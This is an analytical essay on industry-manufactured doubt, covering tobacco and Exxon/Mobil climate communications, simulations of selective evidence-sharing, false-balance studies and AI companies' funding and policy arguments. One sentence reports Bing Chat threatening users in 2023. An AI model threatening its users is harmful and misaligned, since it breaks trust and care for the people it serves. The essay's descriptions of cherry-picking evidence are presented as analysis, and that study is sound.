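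The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies is harder to dismiss. The internal papers quoted in the 2017 study are mostly Exxon's, while the 1997 advertorials were Mobil's, and one company's private knowledge can't show that another was insincere. The reply fills some of this gap with a 1983 Mobil status report, whose writers recorded that doubling CO2 might raise average temperatures by 1.7 to 3.3°C and warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. But they also stressed the scientific uncertainty, which was fair in 1983. The evidence from the 1980s shows Mobil's awareness of the risk more than its acceptance of the science. The objection doesn't apply after 1999, when one company held both sets of papers and kept expressing doubt.

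The coding is also open to question. One of the two authors classified every document, and both then classified a sample of 36 separately. They agreed on 89 percent of the overall ratings, which shows that they applied their rules consistently, but a neutral reader might have chosen different rules. They accept that interpreting texts is partly subjective. A few disputed ratings could not close the gap between 12 percent and 80 percent, although the 80 percent depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt.

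Supran and Oreskes have interests of their own. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the 2017 study and the 2023 one, as Supran and colleagues disclosed. Supran and Oreskes have both advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in them. The funding effect can apply to critics of an industry too. It matters more for the classification of advertisements than for the forecasts, which anyone can compare with the temperature record.

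### The organised campaign

The companies also worked through coalitions and trade associations, where their part was harder to see than in a signed advertorial.

The Global Climate Coalition, which operated from 1989 to 2002, represented oil, coal, car and other companies that opposed limits on emissions. In 1995 its scientific advisers wrote an internal primer on climate science, with Mobil's Leonard Bernstein as lead author. They rejected climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Andrew Revkin reported in *Industry Ignored Its Scientists on Climate* (*The New York Times*, 2009) that the advisers considered the basic science of the greenhouse effect well established. Meanwhile, the coalition was telling lawmakers and journalists that scientists did not properly understand the role of greenhouse gases.

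Revkin reported that the coalition's operating committee asked the advisers to drop the section on contrarians before it approved the primer. William O'Keefe, a former chairman of the coalition, told him that its leaders had not known that their publicity differed from their advisers' views, and had thought the uncertainty justified caution. This could be true, since companies do not always read their experts' reports, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's request.

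The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, led a second effort in 1998, after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. Staff from Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern Company helped write its draft Global Climate Science Communications Plan, along with representatives of several think tanks, including the Marshall Institute. Another participant ran a group that Philip Morris had helped to create.

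The drafters wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". They proposed to recruit and train five independent scientists who had no long record in the climate debate and could speak to the media. This clearly resembles the tobacco industry's search for friendly scientists. When John Cushman described the document in *The New York Times* in April 1998, industry representatives confirmed that it was genuine but said that the plan was tentative. The draft shows what the drafters wanted, but not how much of the plan anyone carried out.

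The sociologist Robert Brulle tried to measure the wider network in *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014). He used tax records to identify 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change, including think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations. Between 2003 and 2010 their combined income was just over $900 million a year. He could trace an average of about $64 million a year to charitable foundations, most of them conservative, and found that donors increasingly gave through intermediaries that hid their names.

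Many of these organisations also worked on taxes, health care and other subjects, so the larger figure isn't the amount spent on climate denial, though people have often misread it that way. The tax records don't show how much went to climate work or how much came from oil companies, whose direct payments might not appear among foundation grants. Brulle's figures show that a large network existed and that much of its funding was hard to trace, but not what the money achieved or whether its recipients believed what they said.

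### From denying the science to arguing about cost

The companies' arguments overlapped over time. Exxon's 1982 briefing already called major changes in energy use premature, given the scientific uncertainty and the likely economic damage. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil combined all the arguments, saying that the science was not conclusive, that a treaty's costs could be devastating, and that governments should not rush to a decision at Kyoto. In 64 percent of the advertorials and 3 percent of the peer-reviewed papers, the companies expressed doubt that the world could limit warming at an acceptable cost.

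In some advertorials from 2002 to 2004, ExxonMobil acknowledged the risks of climate change and said that doing nothing would be irresponsible. Its chief executives were slower to change their message. Lee Raymond said on television in 2005 that the science could not determine whether humans were causing the warming, and Rex Tillerson called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), Supran and Oreskes used software to find which words and topics the company favoured for each audience in 180 documents. They found that its public messages relied heavily on the language of "risk" and consumer "demand". Speaking of climate risk does not deny the science, but it can make an established effect sound merely possible. Stressing demand directs attention to the people who buy the fuel.

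Arguments over cost are not automatically manufactured doubt. How much a society should pay now to avoid later harm is partly a question of values, and the companies were right that cutting emissions quickly would be expensive. But a company can exaggerate the expense, as one of ExxonMobil's predecessors did in 1998 when it published the claim that meeting the Kyoto target would require Americans to stop all driving, close all power plants or shut down every industry. The three-part test can settle disputes over cost only if the company privately held a different estimate.

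### The lawsuits

Since 2017 nearly 60 American state and local governments have sued energy companies over climate damage, according to the National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*. Many of the suits accuse the companies of deceiving the public. The claims usually rest on state nuisance, trespass and consumer protection laws, and the companies have mostly responded that federal law governs these matters.

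A Colorado case may decide that question. The city and county of Boulder sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in April 2018, seeking damages for local harm from climate change. Boulder County has compared the suit to those against the tobacco industry in the 1990s, O'Keefe reports in *Weather Watch*, a local newspaper column. In May 2025, Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision and heard arguments on 5 October 2026.

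Boulder says that its lawsuit seeks compensation for local injuries caused partly by deception, and that it is not trying to regulate emissions elsewhere. The companies say that a local government is using Colorado law to penalise fuel production and emissions around the world. The Trump administration supports the companies and, according to *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026), urged the justices to end the suit.

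The Supreme Court may not answer the main question. Justices Clarence Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson asked whether the Colorado ruling was final enough for the Court to review, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) described the outcome as open after the hearing. The decision was still pending on 20 November 2026, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). The Court is likely to rule by the summer of 2027.

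Lower courts have disagreed about whether such cases can proceed. The supreme courts of Hawaii and Colorado have each let one go forward, and a Honolulu trial judge has refused to decide the Hawaii case for the companies without a trial. Maryland's Supreme Court and the federal appeals court in New York have ruled against local governments. In the Maryland decision, Justice Brynja Booth wrote that "no amount of creative pleading" could hide an attempt to regulate global conduct through state law, according to the National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026). Courts in New Jersey and Washington State have paused other climate cases while they wait for the Boulder decision. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the decision could determine whether more than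 two dozen similar claims proceed.

These rulings are about which law applies and which court should hear the cases, not whether the companies deceived the public. The New York trial did not address that question either. It was about what Exxon told investors about carbon costs. The Boulder decision will also affect how much more evidence comes out, since discovery could add to the record, as it did in the tobacco cases. The record is still thin. The two main studies of ExxonMobil each had 32 internal documents, most of which journalists had found.

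### The three-part test

Mobil in the late 1990s fits the test most closely. A Mobil employee was the lead author of the 1995 primer, the company belonged to a coalition that publicly disputed climate science, and in 1997 it ran a series of advertorials that cast doubt on the science. Exxon had a longer record of private research. One of its scientists reported in 1982 that the company's results agreed with the scientific consensus on the effect of rising CO2. Exxon later helped draft the 1998 plan, and after the two companies merged, ExxonMobil kept publicly questioning whether humans were responsible for climate change until at least the early 2010s. It also funded the Cato Institute, a think tank that published doubts about climate science.

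In the 1980s, staff at both companies accepted that CO2 should warm the planet but had good reason to doubt that anyone could yet observe the warming. A company that said so publicly in 1985 would have been telling the truth. By the late 1990s, the IPCC had reported a human influence on climate and the industry's own advisers had rejected the contrarian case, so companies could no longer honestly express the same doubts.

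The test is harder to apply to the whole industry. Five cigarette makers agreed on a joint position in one hotel, while the opponents of climate policy included oil, coal, electricity and car companies with different interests. Supran and colleagues cite evidence that the oil industry's trade association knew of possible warming by the 1950s, the coal industry by the 1960s, and Total, General Motors and Ford by the 1970s. A company can know of a possible danger without accepting the evidence for it, so each company has to be examined separately.

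Unlike cigarettes, fossil fuels were also essential to the economy, and in 1997 no country could have quickly given them up. The companies' warnings about cost therefore had some substance, and many people outside the industry had a reason to welcome doubt about climate science. Because oil company money was only one source of resistance to climate policy, its separate effect is difficult to measure.

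Tobacco researchers could count deaths among people who already smoked, whereas Exxon's scientists in 1982 were mostly forecasting harm that nobody had yet observed. A company can believe a forecast and still truthfully say that it hasn't come true. It is being deceptive if it conceals what it expects, or if it claims that nobody can make a useful forecast while relying on its own. The same would apply to an AI company's private forecasts of AI R&D automation.

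## How does selective evidence change what people believe?

People who see only genuine results can still reach the wrong conclusion if someone else chooses which results they see. Some of the evidence that tobacco and oil companies circulated was genuine. ExxonMobil's advertorial on the Sargasso Sea reproduced a real temperature record. The tobacco industry's research committee promoted independent studies that suited it, and in 1954 it sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

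Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer simulation to work out how and when this happens. Scientists in the simulation compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one. The new treatment is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. The simulation then repeats four steps:

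1. Scientists who think the new treatment is probably better try it a fixed number of times, for example on ten patients. The others use the old one and learn nothing new.
2. The scientists share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how far new evidence should change a belief.
3. Policymakers, who run no experiments and start out sceptical of the new treatment, update their beliefs on the results of the scientists they listen to.
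4. A propagandist searches all the scientists' results, picks out those in which the new treatment happened to do badly, and sends only those to the policymakers, who treat them as ordinary evidence.

Nobody in this simulation lied or did bad science. Yet under many settings, the scientists became more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only a little behind the scientists'.

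The propagandist was most effective when the two treatments differed little, when studies were small, and when each policymaker listened to few scientists. Adding scientists often made things worse if policymakers kept listening to the same number of them, because a larger community produces more misleading results by chance, which the propagandist can pass on.

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists multiply a policymaker's belief in the truth by a factor greater than 1 in an average round of debate, while a propagandist multiplies it by a factor less than 1. If the product of the two factors is less than 1, each extra round takes the policymaker further from the truth on average. Earlier simulations had suggested that scientists benefit from taking longer to agree, since they are less likely to settle on a wrong theory. But when a propagandist is involved, the longer debate that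 helps scientists can also mislead the public.

### A worked example

Suppose a treatment works either 60 percent or 40 percent of the time, and a policymaker thinks the two equally likely. Each study has ten patients. If *k* of them recover, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by

(0.6/0.4)^*k* × (0.4/0.6)^(10 − *k*) = 1.5^(2*k* − 10)

Six recoveries multiply the odds by 2.25, five leave them unchanged, and four divide them by 2.25.

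Suppose the true rate is 60 percent and 20 teams each study 10 patients, with 120 recoveries among the 200. Together, the studies multiply the odds by 1.5^40, to about 11 million to one in favour of 60 percent. But about one study in six will have four recoveries or fewer by chance, so about three of the 20 should point against 60 percent. If a propagandist shows the policymaker only three studies, with 4, 4 and 3 recoveries, they multiply the odds by 1.5^−2, 1.5^−2 and 1.5^−4. The odds fall to 1.5^−8, or about 1 to 26, and the policymaker's belief in the true rate drops from 0.5 to about 0.04.

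Choosing the highest results misleads just as much in the other direction. If the true rate is 40 percent, three studies with 6, 6 and 7 recoveries raise the policymaker's belief in the false rate of 60 percent to 0.96. A seller could use this method to exaggerate a product's benefits, and an AI company could use it to make investors think its research was speeding up.

| True rate | Studies the policymaker sees | Recoveries | Odds for 60 percent | Belief in 60 percent |
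|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | All 20 | 120 of 200 | 11 million to 1 | Almost 1 |
| 60 percent | Three low ones | 11 of 30 | 1 to 26 | 0.04 |
| 40 percent | All 20 | 80 of 200 | 1 to 11 million | Almost 0 |
| 40 percent | Three high ones | 19 of 30 | 26 to 1 | 0.96 |

A policymaker who also finds some studies independently is harder to mislead. When the true rate is 60 percent, four typical studies with six recoveries each exactly cancel the three the propagandist chose, and eight would raise the policymaker's belief to 0.96. Larger studies help too. If four teams had each treated 50 patients, instead of 20 teams treating ten each, there would be about a four in five chance that at least half the patients recovered in every study, leaving the propagandist with nothing to send.

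The policymaker goes wrong by treating the three studies as a fair sample. If she knew there were 20 studies and the propagandist had sent her every one with fewer than five recoveries, she could infer that the other 17 had five or more. The odds would then be about 45,000 to one in favour of the true rate, even though she had seen only the same three discouraging studies. In practice, outsiders rarely know how many results exist or how someone chose among them.

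A company can also run its own studies and publish only the ones that suit it, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. This works best when each study is as small as possible. If a treatment works for 60 percent of patients, a company with 1,000 patients could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 400 or so failures, making the treatment seem never to work. One study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly give the right answer. In many of the simulations, though, selectively passing on other people's results worked better than biased production, and it is also cheaper and harder to detect.

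### Paying researchers who already agree

A sponsor can also change which results scientists produce. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher in it. Scientists studying the same question often use different methods, and some of those methods tend to produce results that favour the sponsor. The sponsor only has to give grants to researchers who already use those methods.

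Weatherall and colleagues retell the example of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they worked very well. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had paid for the first kind of study but not the second.

Suppose ten laboratories each publish one study a year, five on heartbeat and five on deaths. If a company's grants allow the heartbeat laboratories to publish three studies a year each, 15 of the year's 20 studies will be favourable to the company, instead of five out of ten. The better-funded laboratories will also train more students, who are likely to use the same methods. Every researcher may be honest and may have chosen the method before the company offered any funding.

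Companies can mislead people with accurate research. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Cigarette makers could use his work to suggest that something other than smoking was to blame.

### Reviews of second-hand smoke

*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, which summarised other people's studies on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*.

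The 88 is a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of probabilities. If one in ten reviews by independent authors had found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about nine in ten reviews by industry-linked authors did. That would still be a very large difference between two groups that were supposed to be summarising the same research.

Very few of the reviewers had set rules in advance for finding and including studies, as a systematic review requires. Without such rules, a reviewer can select evidence as the propagandist does in the simulation, intentionally or not. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them, so readers could not take the funding into account.

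The association Barnes and Bero found does not show that the money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have paid people who already thought second-hand smoke was harmless, a process called industrial selection. Either way, the reviews would have much the same effect on a policymaker who read them.

It was also easy to select evidence about second-hand smoke, because the extra risk to a non-smoker is small. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, a 2003 editorial in the *BMJ*, explains that researchers need very large studies to detect such risks. They therefore relied heavily on meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Pooling counters selective sharing by including the studies that the propagandist left out, but only if someone has published them.

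*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) raises the issue of a funding effect in AI research. It cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, where 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. This figure measures how common such ties are, not whether they affect results. Barnes and Bero could look for an effect because they had many reviews of the same question, written by authors with and without industry ties.

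### Balanced news reports

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the doctrine to demand airtime for its own side.

Weatherall and colleagues tested balanced reporting by replacing the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. For many of the model's settings they also did worse than when the journalist reported two results at random, and they never did better.

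In the first set of experiments in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) asked American participants recruited online to estimate the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Everyone saw how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some participants also read one excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew that Koehler had chosen them this way.

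The excerpts made people worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was fairly small in the first two versions of the experiment, about 0.3 standard deviations. It rose to about 0.6 when Koehler made participants pay attention to each excerpt by asking them to rate it.

In a second experiment, 393 people judged how much a panel of economists agreed on one of four policy questions. On the carbon tax question, 93 percent of the panel agreed that a tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. All participants saw the percentages, but some also read a comment from one economist on each side. When there was a strong consensus, those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less than those who saw only the percentages did, and were less likely to say there was enough agreement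 to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on questions that divided the economists.

The effect was again small, accounting for roughly 3 percent of the variation in perceived agreement and 2 percent in the answers about policy. Koehler did not test scientific subjects, or subjects on which people already had strong views. He also measured what participants thought the experts believed, not what the participants believed themselves. But his participants saw the exact numbers, which newspaper readers usually do not, so false balance could mislead more in ordinary reporting. In earlier experiments he reviews, balanced articles made readers think experts disagreed about whether vaccines cause autism, while two studies on other subjects had mixed results.

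Reporters could try to correct for this by stating where most experts stand. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which such a statement led participants to give less weight to people who deny climate change. A simulation in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) suggests why this might help. Simulated researchers chose between the modern theory of oxygen and the older theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. They disagreed without any propagandist because they had seen different parts of the evidence. Those who observed only gases preferred phlogiston, while those who observed mass preferred oxygen. Sharing numerical predictions did not change the first group's preference. That group favoured oxygen only after the others also shared how strongly their evidence supported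 each theory.

However, telling people about a consensus may not change what they want governments to do. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites one experiment in which telling people had no effect on their support for climate policies and another in which it did not change their beliefs about climate change.

### What the public believed about smoking

Gallup first asked Americans about smoking and lung cancer in January 1954, days after the Frank Statement appeared. Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, report that 82 percent had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, and that by June the figure was 90 percent. But only about 40 percent believed it. The finding was already too widely known for the industry to keep it secret. The public's doubts in the first poll came too early to be the campaign's work, so they are better evidence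 of what the industry had to build on.

The table shows answers to Gallup's question of whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. The 1964 figures come from Duch and colleagues, and the rest come from Moore's 1999 Gallup report, *Nine of Ten Americans View Smoking as Harmful*.

| Poll | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 41% | 31% | 29% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
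| May 1960 | 50% | 28% | 21% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| July 1969 | 70% | 11% | 18% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 11% | 9% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 4% | 2% |

These figures are approximate. For 1969, for example, Gallup's own publications give both 64 and 70 percent, and Duch and colleagues give 67.

In eight polls between 1957 and 1963, between 44 and 55 percent of Americans said that smoking causes lung cancer, with no clear upward trend, although the scientific evidence was growing. The share jumped to 62 percent within weeks of the Surgeon General's 1964 report. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the industry's campaign had worked, since the industry was telling people that scientists had not settled the question, and belief rose once the government announced that they had. But the pattern could also have arisen because many Americans smoked and had their own reasons to resist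 bad news, and because no official report had set out the whole case until 1964.

Canada's figures rose similarly, from 38 percent in 1954 to 54 percent in 1963 and 81 percent in 1978. But Canadians used much of the same media, so we can't tell from Canada what Americans would have believed without the campaign.

Changing people's beliefs did not quickly change their behaviour either. In 1954, 45 percent of American adults told Gallup they had smoked in the past week. In 1972 the figure was still 43 percent, although by then 70 percent accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. Blizzard notes in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* that smoking began to decline steadily only after 1972, just after cigarette advertising on radio and television ended, and suggests that limits on marketing and on smoking in public may have reduced smoking more than health education did.

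### When doubt is worth paying for

A campaign gets more expensive as the evidence accumulates. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) models how much a company would choose to spend on one. In the model, an industry emits pollution that may or may not be harmful. The government limits emissions according to what citizens believe, and citizens can't tell the industry's evidence from independent science.

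If scientists think the pollution is harmful with probability *p*, and the industry buys *m* pieces of evidence that it is safe, citizens' belief that it is harmful becomes

*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*^*m*)

where *r* is the factor by which one experiment changes the odds. In the treatment example each patient's result changed the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a campaign here works like adding *m* more patients who all point the same way.

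If creating doubt is ever worth the money, the industry's best policy has three stages. While scientists think harm is unlikely, the industry spends nothing, because regulation will be light anyway. As scientists grow more worried, it spends more and more, just enough to hold citizens' belief in the harm at a fixed level. Once scientists are sure enough of the harm, it suddenly stops spending.

In one numerical example, each experiment gives the right answer about 65 percent of the time. The industry starts paying when scientists put the probability of harm at 0.3, and keeps citizens' belief at 0.3 until scientists reach 0.97. By then it needs about seven pieces of favourable evidence to do so. Beyond that point it stops paying, and citizens' belief jumps to 0.97.

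The industry gives up suddenly because its first purchases of favourable evidence have very little effect once scientists are nearly certain. When scientists' belief is 0.97, a single piece would lower citizens' belief only to about 0.95. The industry would have to buy several more before each one made much difference, and at some point the total cost exceeds what the lighter regulation is worth.

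In this model, a company spends most on doubt shortly before it concedes, when scientists are already close to agreement. Bramoullé and Orset say this fits the long gaps between scientific consensus and effective policy, as well as sudden reversals by industries such as tobacco. But the tobacco companies kept denying the link between smoking and disease for more than thirty years after the 1964 report, much longer than the model predicts. The model leaves out lawsuits, in which sick smokers could have used a cigarette maker's admission of harm as evidence.

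In the same model, a government that cares only about what citizens believe may fund research to give the industry more opportunity to reassure them. Bramoullé and Orset find that an independent funding agency always reduces the damage, sometimes by funding so much research that the industry has little uncertainty left to exploit.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2016), an economics working paper with the same title as Oreskes and Conway's book, models how a firm can profit by undermining the credibility of the science-based groups that advise policymakers. In this model the policymaker faces a fixed cost for acting at all, so a small loss of confidence could be enough to prevent action if the policymaker was already close to deciding against it.

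### How long did the campaigns delay policy?

None of these works estimates how many years of delay the tobacco campaign added. The time between scientific agreement and regulation depends on which dates one chooses. A group of American experts concluded in 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer. Congress required warning labels eight years later, cigarette advertising on radio and television ended after 14 years, and Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in public places after 16. But Congress required the labels within about a year of the 1964 consensus.

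The interval also reflects every other cause of delay. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* notes that nearly half of American adults smoked in 1954, that the industry advertised heavily, and that Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson all smoked. Cigarette makers also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that policy might have changed slowly even if the companies had never paid for a study.

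To isolate the campaign's effect, researchers would need a comparison without it, such as a similar country that the industry had left alone. The simulation provides one, since its designers can remove the propagandist and run it again. But its rounds do not correspond to years, and its policymakers accept everything they receive. Weatherall and colleagues say the model shows more than a mere possibility, but they do not present it as a realistic account of what happened. They argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to think the campaign was an important cause of the delay.

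S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay" (quoted in Hiscott). His remark supports the view that companies expected doubt to give them more time, though he did not say how much.

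## Have AI companies contested evidence of harm in the same way?

Three computer scientists, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that people who want to delay AI regulation now demand proof as tobacco and oil companies once did. They end the paper with the same remark from Green. Other researchers compare AI companies with cigarette makers because of how the AI companies fund universities, lobby or treat their own researchers. Much of this evidence is about Google and Meta, which ran search engines and social networks before they made chatbots, and only some of it concerns the risks of advanced AI.

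### Demands for more evidence

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies training the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Later that year Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should rely on existing rules until they understood how much more risk AI poses than other computer systems.

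Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they think the evidence on AI is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's new Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases in its word choice are harder to find. A harm that has never happened also leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

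They therefore think a lack of evidence may be a good reason for a government to delay banning some use of AI, but is a reason to go ahead with requiring developers to register their models or report on their risks, because the reports would supply some evidence.

To show how alike calls for delay can sound, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess where they came from. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, opposing action on climate change in a 1990 paper, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Lofgren and her colleagues, in their letter to Newsom, objected to a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

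The quotations sound alike, but people use much the same words whether the evidence is strong or weak. The Surgeon General's report had come out the year before the doctor testified, so he was asking for evidence that already existed. Singer had a better case in 1990, five years before the IPCC announced a human influence on the climate. In 2024, Lofgren described the evidence correctly, since no advanced model had caused mass casualties. Her critics can still argue that it is wrong to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that is an argument about how to act under uncertainty. Nobody can tell from a quotation whether the speaker was sincere.

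Casper and colleagues also criticize a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. In it, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other academics wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

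A policymaker might well have read the article differently after learning that one author worked for Meta. Not disclosing this was poor practice, but it was far less serious than the tobacco industry's hidden payments to scientists. Anyone could look up Pineau's job, and Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that a company paid for the article or asked for it.

Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a second paper, in *Science*, in 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that governments should speed up the production of evidence so that they aren't paralysed by a lack of it. He acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to "stymie governance" in the past. His group wants developers to disclose more about how they reduce risks and to let outsiders test models before release. Casper and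 colleagues want much the same, so the two groups mainly disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts companies. The interview describes Li and Liang as Stanford scholars and again doesn't mention their companies.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed both papers, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for asking for evidence. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. They don't want governments to act on such estimates. The merits of their argument don't depend on AI companies' interests, and much of the book criticizes companies for selling AI that doesn't work. But a government that waits is also relying on a guess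 about the risk.

### Doubts about superintelligence

Researchers already doubted that machines would soon surpass humans long before AI companies had much to lose from the idea. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent machines, according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021).

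Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compares AI developers with the tobacco and oil companies. He argues that people whose careers and share options depend on AI will struggle to accept that it is unsafe. He considers it denial to reject the risks of systems already in use, but scepticism to question the risks of future systems, because nobody can test them yet.

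In 2018 the debate about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, was still mostly honest. Sceptics argued in journals rather than through advertising campaigns. Some academics had a motive to play the idea down, because extravagant promises had led to funding cuts in the 1970s and they did not want that to happen again. But the conditions for a campaign to manufacture doubt already existed. Large companies had reason to avoid regulation and could easily find sincere sceptics to promote. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Google's parent company, had both publicly dismissed fears about superintelligence.

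No public evidence shows that an AI company has paid to spread sceptics' views while its own staff believed something else, as the tobacco industry did with Fisher. Several companies have instead issued warnings about advanced AI, though some critics regard these as marketing.

### Money for universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares the tobacco industry's grants to universities with those of 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous tobacco links who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

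The researchers looked up every tenure-track computer science professor at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies, along with any other ties, such as company funding during a doctorate, a consultancy or an internship.

| Professors | Number | Had a grant or award | Had any tie | Any tie, as share of those with known records | Any tie, as share of all |
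|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 125 | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 | 75 | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 32 | 97% | 65% |

The 88 percent that Hiscott cites is for professors working on AI, and it leaves out 50 of the 135 because their websites had too little information. Depending on how many of those 50 had ties, the true share could be from 56 to 93 percent. The measure is also very broad, because it counts a summer internship decades ago the same as a large current grant.

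Abdalla and Abdalla also found that ten of 17 opinion articles on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author who had taken money from these companies. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent position at one of the companies. The exception featured heads of AI from big banks.

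The researchers did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, as Barnes and Bero did for second-hand smoke, so their counts can't show whether funding affected the conclusions. They do give a few examples of a company using academics. Schmidt once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it, and a former Google policy employee described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google has itself argued that funding biases research, dismissing a critical non-profit's work because Oracle, a rival, had paid for it.

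Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to influence academia, because they can't prove it without internal documents like those that lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release. They think money can shape a field without anyone intending it, as professors seek grants and adjust their questions to suit funders. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly because it causes revulsion. Colleagues who read early versions had insisted that peer review was enough protection, and the Abdallas wanted them to consider whether they would accept that answer from a cigarette company.

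### The companies' own researchers and critics

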